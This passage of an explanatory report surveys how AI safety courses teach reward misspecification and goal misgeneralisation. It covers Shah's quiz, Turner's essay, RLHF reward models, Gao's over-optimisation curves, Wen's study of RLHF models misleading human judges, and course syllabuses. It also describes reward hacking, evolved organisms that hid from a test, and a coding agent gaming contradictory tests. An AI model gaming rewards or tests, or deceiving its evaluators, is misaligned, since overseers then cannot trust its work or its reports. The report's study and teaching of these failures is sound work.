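Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers about both versions. A majority said that the first was outer misalignment, and almost everyone said that the second was inner misalignment. But the second version only adds details that could also be true of the first, so anyone who is certain that the second is inner misalignment cannot also be certain that the first is outer. For example, someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the system in the first version was deceiving its trainers can be at most 70% confident that it shows outer misalignment.

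A researcher can consistently give both answers if they think deception is very unlikely in the first story. One reader of Shah's account said this was roughly their reasoning, though they found the first story ambiguous. Shah doubts that many of his respondents reasoned this way. One of his guesses is that people go by how the story is told, answering "outer" if it focuses on the training process and "inner" if it focuses on what the system was thinking.

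The quiz was informal, and Shah gives no exact counts. He says the researchers quickly changed their minds once they discussed it, so the quiz is better evidence of first reactions than of what experts would conclude after more thought. Course participants who have a few minutes to label a case also rely on first reactions.

### Where to draw the line

Shah considers three ways to make the distinction precise, and finds fault with each. The first compares objectives, as in the gaps between U, V and W, which requires knowing what V is. In the story, V could be a programmer's judgement of how well a change works, in which case the farms score badly and the failure is inner, or it could be the chance that a programmer merges the change, in which case the farms score very well and the failure is outer. Both descriptions fit everything that happened in training, and differ only about the reward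 the system would have received in a situation that never came up. Shah accepts that this is less of a problem when a computer program calculates the reward, as in simple games.

Shah accepted a further objection from one commenter. Developers can often find out what reward the system would have received, by asking the raters or running the reward function. But a reward the system never received cannot have influenced what it learned, so it is an odd basis for classifying the failure. The objection also counts against this report's earlier test of asking how the interviewers would have graded lessons for immigrant children, because those hypothetical grades had no effect on the program.

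The second way is to look only at the feedback the system actually received. The misalignment is outer if some of that feedback was bad, and inner if all of it was good but the system generalised badly. This is practical because each label points to its own remedy. It also classifies the tutoring examples correctly without any hypothetical grades. But someone still has to decide what counts as good feedback, and the labels depend on that decision.

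| What good feedback rewards | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Useful code, whatever the system's reasons | Inner | Inner |
| Useful code that the system wrote for good reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |

In its post on goal misgeneralisation, Google DeepMind (2022) implicitly adopts the first row. It points out that a deceptive system and a well-intentioned one would behave identically in training, so either could emerge even if the specification rewards only intended behaviour. The second row, oddly, treats a system's secret plans as a fault in the feedback, although most people would regard them as the clearest case of inner misalignment.

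The third way is to ask whether the main cause of the failure was the rewards or the system's tendency to generalise in a certain way. Shah considers this an improvement for informal thinking, but many failures have no single main cause. The second way is similarly hard to apply when only some of the feedback is wrong. If raters made three mistakes in 10,000 judgements and the system went badly wrong, it is unclear whether three mistakes are enough to call the failure outer misalignment.

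Another commenter defended the distinction for systems that developers reward only for external behaviour. On this view, both stories describe inner misalignment, because the programmers never rewarded the system for doing something they did not want. This is clear and consistent, and it corresponds to the first row of the table. But the same commenter thought that training on behaviour alone was almost certainly a terrible plan, and that the labels stop being meaningful once developers also reward a system for what it is thinking. A different commenter, who had also thought carefully about the question and found some use for the distinction, gave the opposite answer and attributed both stories to poor reward specification, since nobody had properly defined the reward.

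Shah accepts that some cases are clear. He counts the boat that circled for points as specification gaming, and the agent in the platform game CoinRun that learned to run to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin as goal misgeneralisation. For anything more complicated, he would drop the labels and discuss the quality of the feedback, the range of training situations and what the system knows that its overseers do not. He thinks the two ideas are more useful for planning, where one step is to build a process that gives good feedback and another is to look for new situations in which the system would still act badly.

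### DeepMind's version of the exercise

Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook*, for a short Google DeepMind course with 75 minutes of recorded talks and exercises, comes close to following this advice. It replaces outer and inner misalignment with three kinds of failure and uses two questions to tell them apart.

| Kind of failure | Was the training data incorrect? | Does the system act competently towards a goal? |
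|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | No | Yes |
| Capability misgeneralisation | No | No |

The last row lets students classify a system that is simply bad at its task, which BlueDot's case-study exercise did not let them do. However, the table omits one of the four possible combinations of answers to its two yes-or-no questions, the one in which the data is incorrect and the system is incompetent. This would happen if the tutoring company trained its program to raise test marks and the program taught so confusingly that marks fell.

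Students then classify four real cases, and can also answer "It depends". The workbook doesn't include solutions, but the table provides most of them. The Lego robot was gaming its specification, as was an agent playing the video game Qbert, which repeatedly lured an enemy off a cliff because this earned enough points for an extra life each time. Capability misgeneralisation best fits the language model GPT-3's failure to repeat an unusual string of characters, because the model was not competently pursuing any goal.

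In the remaining case, InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, gave a user detailed instructions for breaking into a neighbour's house. If the raters had rewarded answers like this, the training data was incorrect. If they had seen only harmless requests and judged those correctly, the model learned to be helpful and kept helping when it should have refused. Students don't know which happened, so they should choose the extra option, "It depends", and say what it depends on. Most of Shah's researchers missed this answer. The University of Oxford's course *AI Safety and Alignment* is more hands-on, and its first day includes a lab on both specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation in small grid worlds.

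### Does a trained system want its reward?

Another exercise in the DeepMind workbook uses a robot whose program needs no training. The program considers every possible plan, predicts the consequences, scores them with a metric and carries out the plan with the highest score. The designers want the robot to push one box into a hole, but the metric gives a point for every box it pushes in. They also install a security camera as a precaution. If someone watching would stop the robot after the first box, the robot would score higher by blocking the camera.

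This program consists of instructions to maximise the metric, so the metric is its goal and there is no gap between V and W. Much teaching about misspecification describes trained systems as though they worked the same way. *Week 6*, for instance, encourages participants to "think like a reward maximizer".

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, objects to this in his essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting its reward to completing the task when it can't have both. He does not expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents by default. In his view, all that reward does automatically is strengthen whatever computations led up to it.

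Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the steps that came before it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button changes its behaviour, but nothing in its training has strengthened a desire to press the button. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

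Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it above all else. The robot that learned to stack on the left-hand block illustrates the same point.

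This answer works best when the reward is accurate. Suppose raters wrongly approve of bad work in 5% of cases. A system that aims for approval can collect those rewards, while one that sincerely aims to do the task cannot, so training may favour the first. Critics of the essay made a similar argument. A system could also collect the extra rewards through narrow habits, as the Lego robot presumably did. Whether training produces such habits or a general desire for approval is an empirical question.

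Turner acknowledges several other limits to his argument. He applies it only to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly from its rewards, and he grants that some people do seem to value reward for its own sake. He makes a larger concession in a 2025 note. In 2022, he had not understood that a language model's earlier training on text would let it think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning. He now says that RLHF "may well reinforce such thoughts". The essay is therefore weaker evidence about chatbots than about the rubbish robot.

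Even if Turner is right, misspecification does harm, because training strengthens drilling whether or not the tutoring program cares about marks. But his view changes what we should predict in new situations. If the school abolished the test, a program that wanted marks would have no reason to go on drilling, but one with a habit of drilling would probably continue. If the program gained access to the database of marks, one that wanted marks would have a reason to change them, while one with a habit of drilling might ignore them. Turner also recommends that researchers stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise, and think instead about how to grow good cognition in a system. That seems too strong, because the choice of reward is one of the main influences on the cognition that develops.

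A reader raised the objection while the Atlas's chapter on specification was still a draft. The draft stated that when a reward becomes an agent's objective, the agent will do everything it can to maximise it. The reader called this either ambiguous or incorrect, cited Turner's essay and suggested that a proxy reward can instead reinforce undesired behaviour, which the system then learns. The author replied that an earlier draft had a whole subsection on Turner's argument. That subsection had moved to a planned chapter on goal misgeneralisation and inner alignment, where it would help distinguish what a system pursues from what its trainers reward.

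The author also adopted the reader's wording almost exactly. But the Atlas's published section on specification still has a sentence attributing the problem to most models being "designed as goal optimizers". Moving the subsection also has a drawback, because a student who reads only the chapter on misspecification will learn how a reward can be wrong, but will need another chapter to learn that a system may not be pursuing its reward at all. Ngo's curriculum put both points in the same week.

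### What participants thought of the course

BlueDot has published unusually detailed feedback on its 2024 course. Jones reports that participants gave the core resources an average of 4.35 out of 5 across 6,118 ratings. The average for all 8,400 ratings was 4.27, which implies about 4.1 for everything outside the core. Videos scored slightly higher than other core resources. In interviews and surveys, participants often said their favourite activities were those in which they research a topic and explain it to a partner.

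These figures show that people liked the course, but they don't measure what people understood. Someone can give a clear article on inner misalignment five stars and still misclassify Shah's first story. Jones found that almost all the very low ratings came from a roughly equal mix of people who thought the material too easy and people who thought it too hard, so the same low score could come from someone who understood everything or someone who understood very little. The 6,118 figure also counts ratings, not people, and those who drop out stop rating. About a quarter of participants did not attend the last session of the learning phase.

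BlueDot could easily test participants directly by giving them a few unfamiliar cases before and after the course. Participants would classify each case and say what further information they would need, and BlueDot would mark their reasoning as well as their classifications. The retrospective contains no such results.

In a footnote, Jones calls attendance "a proxy metric" because some participants skipped the project sessions and met their facilitator individually instead. Ratings are also a proxy, and BlueDot uses them to choose readings. It removed an article on the chip maker Nvidia that had averaged 3.7 and looked for replacements for other poorly rated readings. Using ratings this way probably improves the course, but it could also remove a difficult reading that participants disliked but learned a lot from.

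## Learned reward models in university courses

To train a chatbot, developers often ask people to compare answers, train a second model to predict their choices, and use its predictions as the reward. Seven university courses with public schedules for 2025 or 2026 all cover this kind of training, and most also have a session on how rewards go wrong.

### From comparisons to a score

Training usually starts with a language model that has learned to imitate good answers written by people. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers repeat this many thousands of times, then train a reward model, which is a language model that outputs a number instead of text. If the two answers get scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

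1/(1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict which one a person will prefer. It uses the same curve as the model of Harriet's fallible decisions about hotel rooms. If the first answer scores 1 and the second scores 0, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 73%. If the person actually chose the second, the training algorithm lowers the first answer's score and raises the second's.

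The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. A high score therefore means raters are likely to prefer an answer to the alternatives, which may all be bad. The formula also gives each answer a single score for all raters. If 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, short answers will score about 0.4 higher, and a system that maximises the score will always give short answers.

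### Using the score and limiting the change

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n selection*, in which the language model generates *n* answers and the developers keep the one the reward model scores highest. In RLHF, a reinforcement learning algorithm instead adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

A reward model learns from particular kinds of answers, and its scores may mean little for answers unlike those. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The system then maximises the average of

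*r* − λ log(π/π₀),

where π is the new model's probability of giving an answer, π₀ is the original model's, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The average of log(π/π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the new model's answers become less typical of the original.

Suppose a user makes a false claim. The original model corrects it 90% of the time and agrees 10% of the time, but the reward model scores a correction 1 and agreement 2. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/λ), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

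| Strength of penalty (λ) | Chance of agreeing | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0 | 100% | 2.30 |

The penalty limits the damage in this case, but it does not depend on which answer is right. If the original model had agreed 90% of the time and the reward model had correctly favoured corrections, the same penalty would have limited the improvement just as much.

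Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things: what developers truly want, such as a correct answer; the ratings given by people with limited time; and the automatic reward that stands in for those ratings during training. A reward model can therefore be a bad proxy because it mispredicts the ratings, or because it accurately predicts the raters' mistakes. Training on more human comparisons should reduce the mispredictions, but it won't help with the raters' mistakes if they keep making them.

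### Over-optimisation against a synthetic judge

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known measurement of the gap between a reward model and the judge it is trained to imitate. Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far developers could optimise against a reward model before the results got worse. Human raters would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised language models against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

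The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* selection, it followed the curve

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. The slope is α − 2β*d*, so the curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where *R* = α²/4β. No one needs to measure the divergence in this case, because it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

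The constants in this table are illustrative, with α = 1 throughout.

| *d* | KL divergence | Answers to choose from (*n*) | Gold score if β = 0.1 | Gold score if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 | −10 |

With β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at *d* = 5 and returns to its starting level at *d* = 10. Doubling β halves both the peak and the distance at which it occurs. The third column shows how slowly best-of-*n* selection moves away from the original model. With the better proxy (β = 0.1), reaching the peak this way would take 200 billion answers to a prompt, which is more than anyone would generate.

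Gao and colleagues tested the formula well, choosing it from experiments with up to 1,000 answers and then running one with 60,000 (a *d* of about 3.2). For reinforcement learning they fitted a different curve, *d*(α − β log *d*), which can't be right close to zero because its slope there is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence for the same gain, so the same *d* represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

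"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also reports some counterintuitive results. In the experiments, penalising the model for moving away from the original acted like stopping the training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. This is a small piece of evidence against a simple reading of Russell and Norvig's claim that a wrong objective does more damage in a more intelligent system. However, the comparison covers only two model sizes, and both models could only write text.

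Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy will then average 1 point above the mean on the gold model, and those that score 4 above will average 2 above. A higher proxy score still predicts a higher gold score, so the errors must have some other pattern, for instance a few kinds of bad answer that the proxy rates very highly.

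The experiment treats the gold score as correct by definition, so it cannot test whether the judge is any good. A proxy that copied the gold score perfectly would have no errors, whereas one that copied human raters perfectly would reproduce their mistakes.

### Later work on the curve

Some newer methods train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds over-optimisation in these methods too. Its gold score is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The paper fits Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning to these scores, but a quadratic in *d*, the shape they found for best-of-*n* selection, fits about as well. The rise and fall in the gold score is therefore better established than the exact formula.

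Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation, but no neat rule for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose such a rule. They prove in a simplified model that the average gain over the original model cannot exceed

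σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in the quality of answers, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms in brackets is smaller sets the limit. Developers who allow little divergence waste some of their data, and those with little data gain nothing from allowing more.

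If σ is 1 and *p* is 1%, 10,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.3, and a million support at most 4.5. A hundred times as much data raises that maximum by only 37%. The divergence worth allowing rises from about 5.3 to 9.9.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and a 70-billion-parameter gold model whose verdicts counted as correct. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It lets developers relate the penalty to the amount of data they have, which they could not do in 2022. But the theory is better at explaining why gains level off than why they reverse. In the simplified model, a suitable choice of comparisons guarantees a fixed fraction of the maximum gain however much divergence the developers allow. The simplified model also assumes that the quality of each answer is independent and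 normally distributed, which rules out a systematic loophole.

### When people are the judges

Wen and colleagues compared people's ratings with the right answers, which Gao's setup could not do. In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks can be checked reliably, the first against answers from untimed readers and the second with an average of 34 tests per problem.

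For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They noticed that people who checked programs wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the collection. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

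Thirty-five people judged answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students judged programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts. After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate at either task, but the judges approved of their work more often.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
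|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance. The trained models learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read. One program passed all the tests the judge thought of but only 26.8% of the proper tests.

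A developer without the right answers would have to treat human approval as the gold score, and by that measure the training in Wen and colleagues' study would have looked like a success. In a control experiment, they trained the models on correctness itself. Accuracy improved, and the wrong outputs misled people much less often, which supports the conclusion that the reward caused the problem.

The result for questions is stronger than the result for programs. In the program task, the reward was designed to resemble the judges' own checks, so a model trained on it would be expected to write programs that passed them. Only ten people judged the programs, and the rise in their error rates just reaches conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.049, against 0.003 for each version of the question task). The main doubt about the question result is the three-minute limit. The judges used all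 of it, and with an hour each they might have caught many of the errors, but a short limit is realistic for people who rate answers in bulk. The models had about 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in newer systems.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance on their model, although it had worked almost perfectly on one that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code. A course that demonstrates detectors only on models built to misbehave could therefore leave students too optimistic about them.

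### Seven courses

The seven courses in the table below assess their students, ran in 2025 or 2026, and have dated schedules online. They came from a non-exhaustive search for public syllabuses, so they favour lecturers who publish in English. Princeton's seminar, Stanford's introductory safety course and the University of Oxford's one-week module have already been mentioned. The other four are Harvard University's *CS 2881R* (2025), UMass's *CS 690S* (2026), Saarland University's *LLM safety (UdS, Winter 25-26)* (2025) and UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025). The table takes Stanford's readings from *Starting thoughts on RLHF*, a blog post by someone working through them, possibly for an earlier year. The formalism column is based on session titles and readings, so lecturers may well cover more in class.

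| Course | Session on misspecification | Readings | Formalism | Work that students do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Specifying the right rewards (12 February 2025) | A choice of papers, including Gao and colleagues; Wen and colleagues a week later | Over-optimisation curves, assistance games | Debates, written responses, project |
| Harvard University | Scheming, reward hacking and deception (23 October 2025) | An overview of reward hacking, inverse reward design, goal misgeneralisation | Policy gradients, in an earlier session | Group experiment on impossible tasks |
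| Stanford | Reward functions, alignment and human preferences (30 September 2025) | A paper on the limits of RLHF | Reward functions | Weekly quizzes, project, peer reviews |
| UMass | Reward hacking (13 February 2026) | Usually two papers for each class | Inverse reinforcement learning, models of preference | Programming, critiques, quizzes, project |
| Saarland University | Reward hacking (7 January 2026) | Gao and colleagues; Wen and colleagues suggested | Over-optimisation curves | Presentation, and a term paper for extra credits |
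| UC San Diego | None by name; a lecture covers RLHF and safety alignment (9 October 2025) | A student presentation on OpenAI's published specification for its models | RLHF | Weekly homework, project, quiz |
| University of Oxford | Outer and inner alignment (13 October 2025) | None listed | Grid worlds | Labs, 1,500-word report on an alignment failure |

Six of the seven courses have a lecture, seminar or lab on misspecified rewards. Only Princeton and Saarland list Gao and colleagues' 2022 paper, and both also list Wen's. The two papers are a good combination, because a student who reads only Gao's could conclude that more comparisons would solve the problem.

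The courses differ in when they teach reward hacking. UMass covers it a month before RLHF, as part of ordinary reinforcement learning. Harvard and Saarland first teach how developers train chatbots and later what can go wrong. UMass spends the most time on mathematics, with lectures on maximum-entropy and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, models of human preference and performance guarantees for RLHF. Its course description also contains the same criticism Russell and Norvig make, that machine learning normally takes the objective as given.

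Boaz Barak, who teaches the Harvard course and also works at OpenAI, is more positive about measurement. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, he writes that researchers have repeatedly been able to improve on an objective once they can measure it. Gao's curve fits this description as it rises, but its later fall shows the danger when the measure is only a proxy. Barak also says the course might consider how to define reward hacking precisely.

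Princeton's debates suit these papers well. One student presents a paper for up to eight minutes, two others defend it and two criticise it, and the class scores it before and after. The critics must say which experiments are missing. In the paper by Gao and colleagues, the obvious omission is an experiment with human judges and known right answers, and the following week's readings include one.

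UC Santa Barbara's general AI course, *CS165A*, follows the chapter numbers of the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. By 18 November, its schedule had assigned chapter 1, which contains the argument against fixed objectives, and chapters on search, logic, probability and learning, but not chapters 16, 18 or 22, which contain the mathematics of uncertain objectives. Rutgers University's general AI course, *CS 440* (2025), assigned chapters 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 and part of chapter 14 in its first five weeks. It uses chapter 14 for conditional independence, which matches the third edition. If students use that edition, their book contains neither the off-switch game nor assistance games.

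### Producing the failure in class

Students can produce a misspecification without a computer. *Alignment*, Moore and Gottlieb's slides for another Stanford course, CS 186, includes an exercise in which teams of students treat moral principles as specifications. A red team looks for ways to satisfy a principle as written and still get a bad result, and a blue team rewrites the principle to keep its original intention.

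One of the principles is to make the worst-off as well-off as possible. Suppose three people have wellbeing of 2, 6 and 9. The red team can raise the lowest figure from 2 to 6 by killing the person with a wellbeing of 2. The blue team might reply that anyone alive today still counts, with a wellbeing of 0 if they die, which makes killing the worst option. The red team could then prevent the birth of anyone likely to be badly off, and the blue team would have to decide whether that is a loophole or a reasonable policy. The students may then disagree about the principle's purpose rather than its wording.

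Students in Harvard's AI safety course measure a failure in a real system. For the session on reward hacking, the syllabus assigns a group to demonstrate how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead to lying or scheming. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, groups of about four prepared these experiments over several weeks, with a budget of roughly $50, and presented them in around 15 minutes.

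A simple version would ask a coding agent to write a function that passes two tests, one requiring *f*(2) = 4 and the other *f*(2) = 5. The agent could report the contradiction, or it could write a function that counts its calls and returns 4 the first time and 5 the second. Since no honest solution can pass both tests, students can recognise every pass as gaming without a gold model or human raters.

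If the agent cheated in 12 of 50 runs, the students could estimate the rate at 24%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. They could then repeat the experiment after telling the agent that it may declare a task impossible. If it cheated in only 3 of 50 runs this time, that would suggest that much of the cheating came from the original instructions.

This would measure how an already trained agent behaves when it cannot succeed honestly, which may be a poor guide to how often it cheats on ordinary tasks. It also wouldn't show which rewards produced the behaviour. To see that, students would have to train a system themselves, first on a faulty reward and then on a corrected one. Grid worlds like those in Oxford's lab are small enough for this.

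## The standard examples and what each one shows

Few students train a faulty system themselves, so most learn about misspecification from a small set of cases that teachers describe in a sentence or show in a short video clip. The original reports contain details that affect what each case can show. Those details bear on whether the proxy was a serious attempt to capture the goal, whether the fault lay in the objective or in how the system generalised, and whether the case supports claims about severe harm.

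### The boat race

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a computer game in which boats race around a course. They wanted the boat to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the others, and used the game's score as the reward. But players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points directly for making progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

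Most people who play the game are presumably trying to win the race, so the comparison with human players is less informative than it sounds. The agent's own alternatives are a more important comparison. OpenAI reports that circling earned more points than completing the course normally, so it was the better strategy under this reward.

The game's makers designed the score for people, who don't need points to know that they should finish a race. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms. The case is therefore a good warning against borrowing a measure without checking it. It is poor evidence that goals are hard to specify, since a program can easily record when a boat crosses the line. Winning a race looks like a counterexample to a claim in the discussion plan *Week 6*, which uses the boat race while also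 telling participants that it is probably impossible to write a reward that measures a target exactly.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, but in OpenAI's account they were the whole reward. The difference affects the remedy. Basing a shaping reward on a potential function would stop it from rewarding the boat for going in circles, but if the underlying reward includes nothing for finishing, the boat still has no incentive to finish.

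*Week 6* suggests adding a reward for crossing the finish line, but this can create a new problem. The figures below assume a fixed time limit and are invented, except for the 20% advantage for circling.

| Plan | Points from targets | Total with 500 points for finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Race normally | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Circle until time runs out | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Circle, then head for the finish | 1,100 | 1,600 |

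The bonus makes racing better than circling, but the best plan is now to circle for as long as possible and finish at the last moment. The designers could instead reward only finishing, with a larger reward for finishing sooner. This objective would be correct, but an untrained boat might never reach the finish line by accident, and would then have no reward to learn from.

Clark and Amodei call the boat's behaviour harmless and amusing in a video game. They claim only that imperfect proxies often work well and sometimes lead to undesired or dangerous actions. *Case Study* (2025), a Broadview Press teaching case on the boat, asks students what broader lessons it offers for autonomous vehicles, robotics and resource management. A sensible answer would include the differences, since the boat's fault was obvious to anyone who watched it for a minute and its crashes did no real harm. Krakovna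 and colleagues add that such behaviour is a good sign for researchers who only want to know how well an algorithm maximises a score.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Six months later, OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for learning a reward from such feedback. The grasping hand was one of that method's failures.

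The hand that hovered between the camera and the ball is the claw from Hendrycks's textbook. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. The post does not report how many evaluators the hand fooled or how often the behaviour appeared across repeated training runs.

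*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which Krakovna and colleagues cite for the case, does not mention the hand in its text. It does describe a different failure. In the paper's method, people keep comparing new clips of the agent as it improves. When the researchers instead used only comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to rallies that repeated the same sequence endlessly.

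The two failures need different remedies. The Pong agent had reached situations that the early comparisons did not cover, so new comparisons could improve its reward model. More comparisons would not have corrected the other failure, because evaluators who saw the hand from the same angle would have repeated their mistake.

Both cases come from research that mostly reported success. Christiano and colleagues found that training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the real reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, and OpenAI judged the result much less elegant. A student who sees only the hand example could easily think the method worked less well than it did.

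The robot hand is more instructive than the boat race. Its proxy was human judgement, which designers use when they can't write the goal down, and unlike the boat race score, it was a serious attempt to capture the goal. The fault was in the feedback, because the evaluators chose the wrong clips. The example is weak evidence about severe harm, since the researchers noticed the problem and easily fixed it by adding white lines to help evaluators judge depth. The worry is about tasks where no such fix is available. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is better evidence for that, because judges with limited time accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained on human feedback.

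### Creatures that fell instead of running

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. A computer program varied their bodies and the networks that controlled their joints, tested each creature, and bred from those that scored highest. Sims wanted creatures that could move across land, so he measured each one's average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and simply fell over. Some also somersaulted to travel further.

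Suppose the simulator tracks the middle of the body and the foot stays in place. A tower 20 metres tall that topples flat moves its middle about 10 metres sideways, which averages 1 metre per second over a 10-second trial. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much, as long as it lands before time runs out. Evolving a taller body also takes much smaller changes than evolving legs and the coordination to use them.

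Average velocity was a reasonable measure, but the way each test began created a loophole. A tall creature started with stored energy, which it could turn into speed by falling. Sims stopped the exploit by letting the creatures settle before he began to reward movement. This still counts as misspecification in Krakovna's broad sense, which includes the choice of training environment as well as the reward. It is not a failure of generalisation, because evolution had selected the creatures for falling.

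Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, but his first correction to the scoring worked less well. He initially scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some scored well because they were tall towers that never moved. He then scored the creatures by how high their lowest block got off the ground, and scores improved almost tenfold. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. His case would suit the exercise in *Week 6* better than the boat does, because it shows a plausible correction that failed.

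Lehman and colleagues also describe cases closer to present concerns. One system evolved repairs for faulty software. To fix a program that sorted numbers, it made the program return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which every candidate received full marks.

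Charles Ofria tried to stop the simulated organisms he was studying from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test by its inputs and stopped reproducing during it. He then made the inputs match those of the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up reproduction, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

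We can learn little about severe harm from these cases alone. They are useful because mutation and selection produced behaviour that looks like cheating, and even like hiding from an examiner, in systems that had no concept of a test. Similar behaviour in a language model is therefore not enough evidence to conclude that the model planned it.

The story of the falling creatures is better attested than most. Sims co-wrote the 2018 collection, and his *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes a video with outtakes of the unexpected ways his creatures cheated.

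### Krakovna's list and what it cannot show

Students mostly meet these cases through the DeepMind article by Krakovna and colleagues. It is a core reading in MAIA's week on outer alignment and in another eight-week programme, *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025). It discusses the boat, the hand, the Lego robot, and a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. It also links to a longer list, which had around 60 examples in April 2020. The list combined earlier collections with cases that AI researchers sent in.

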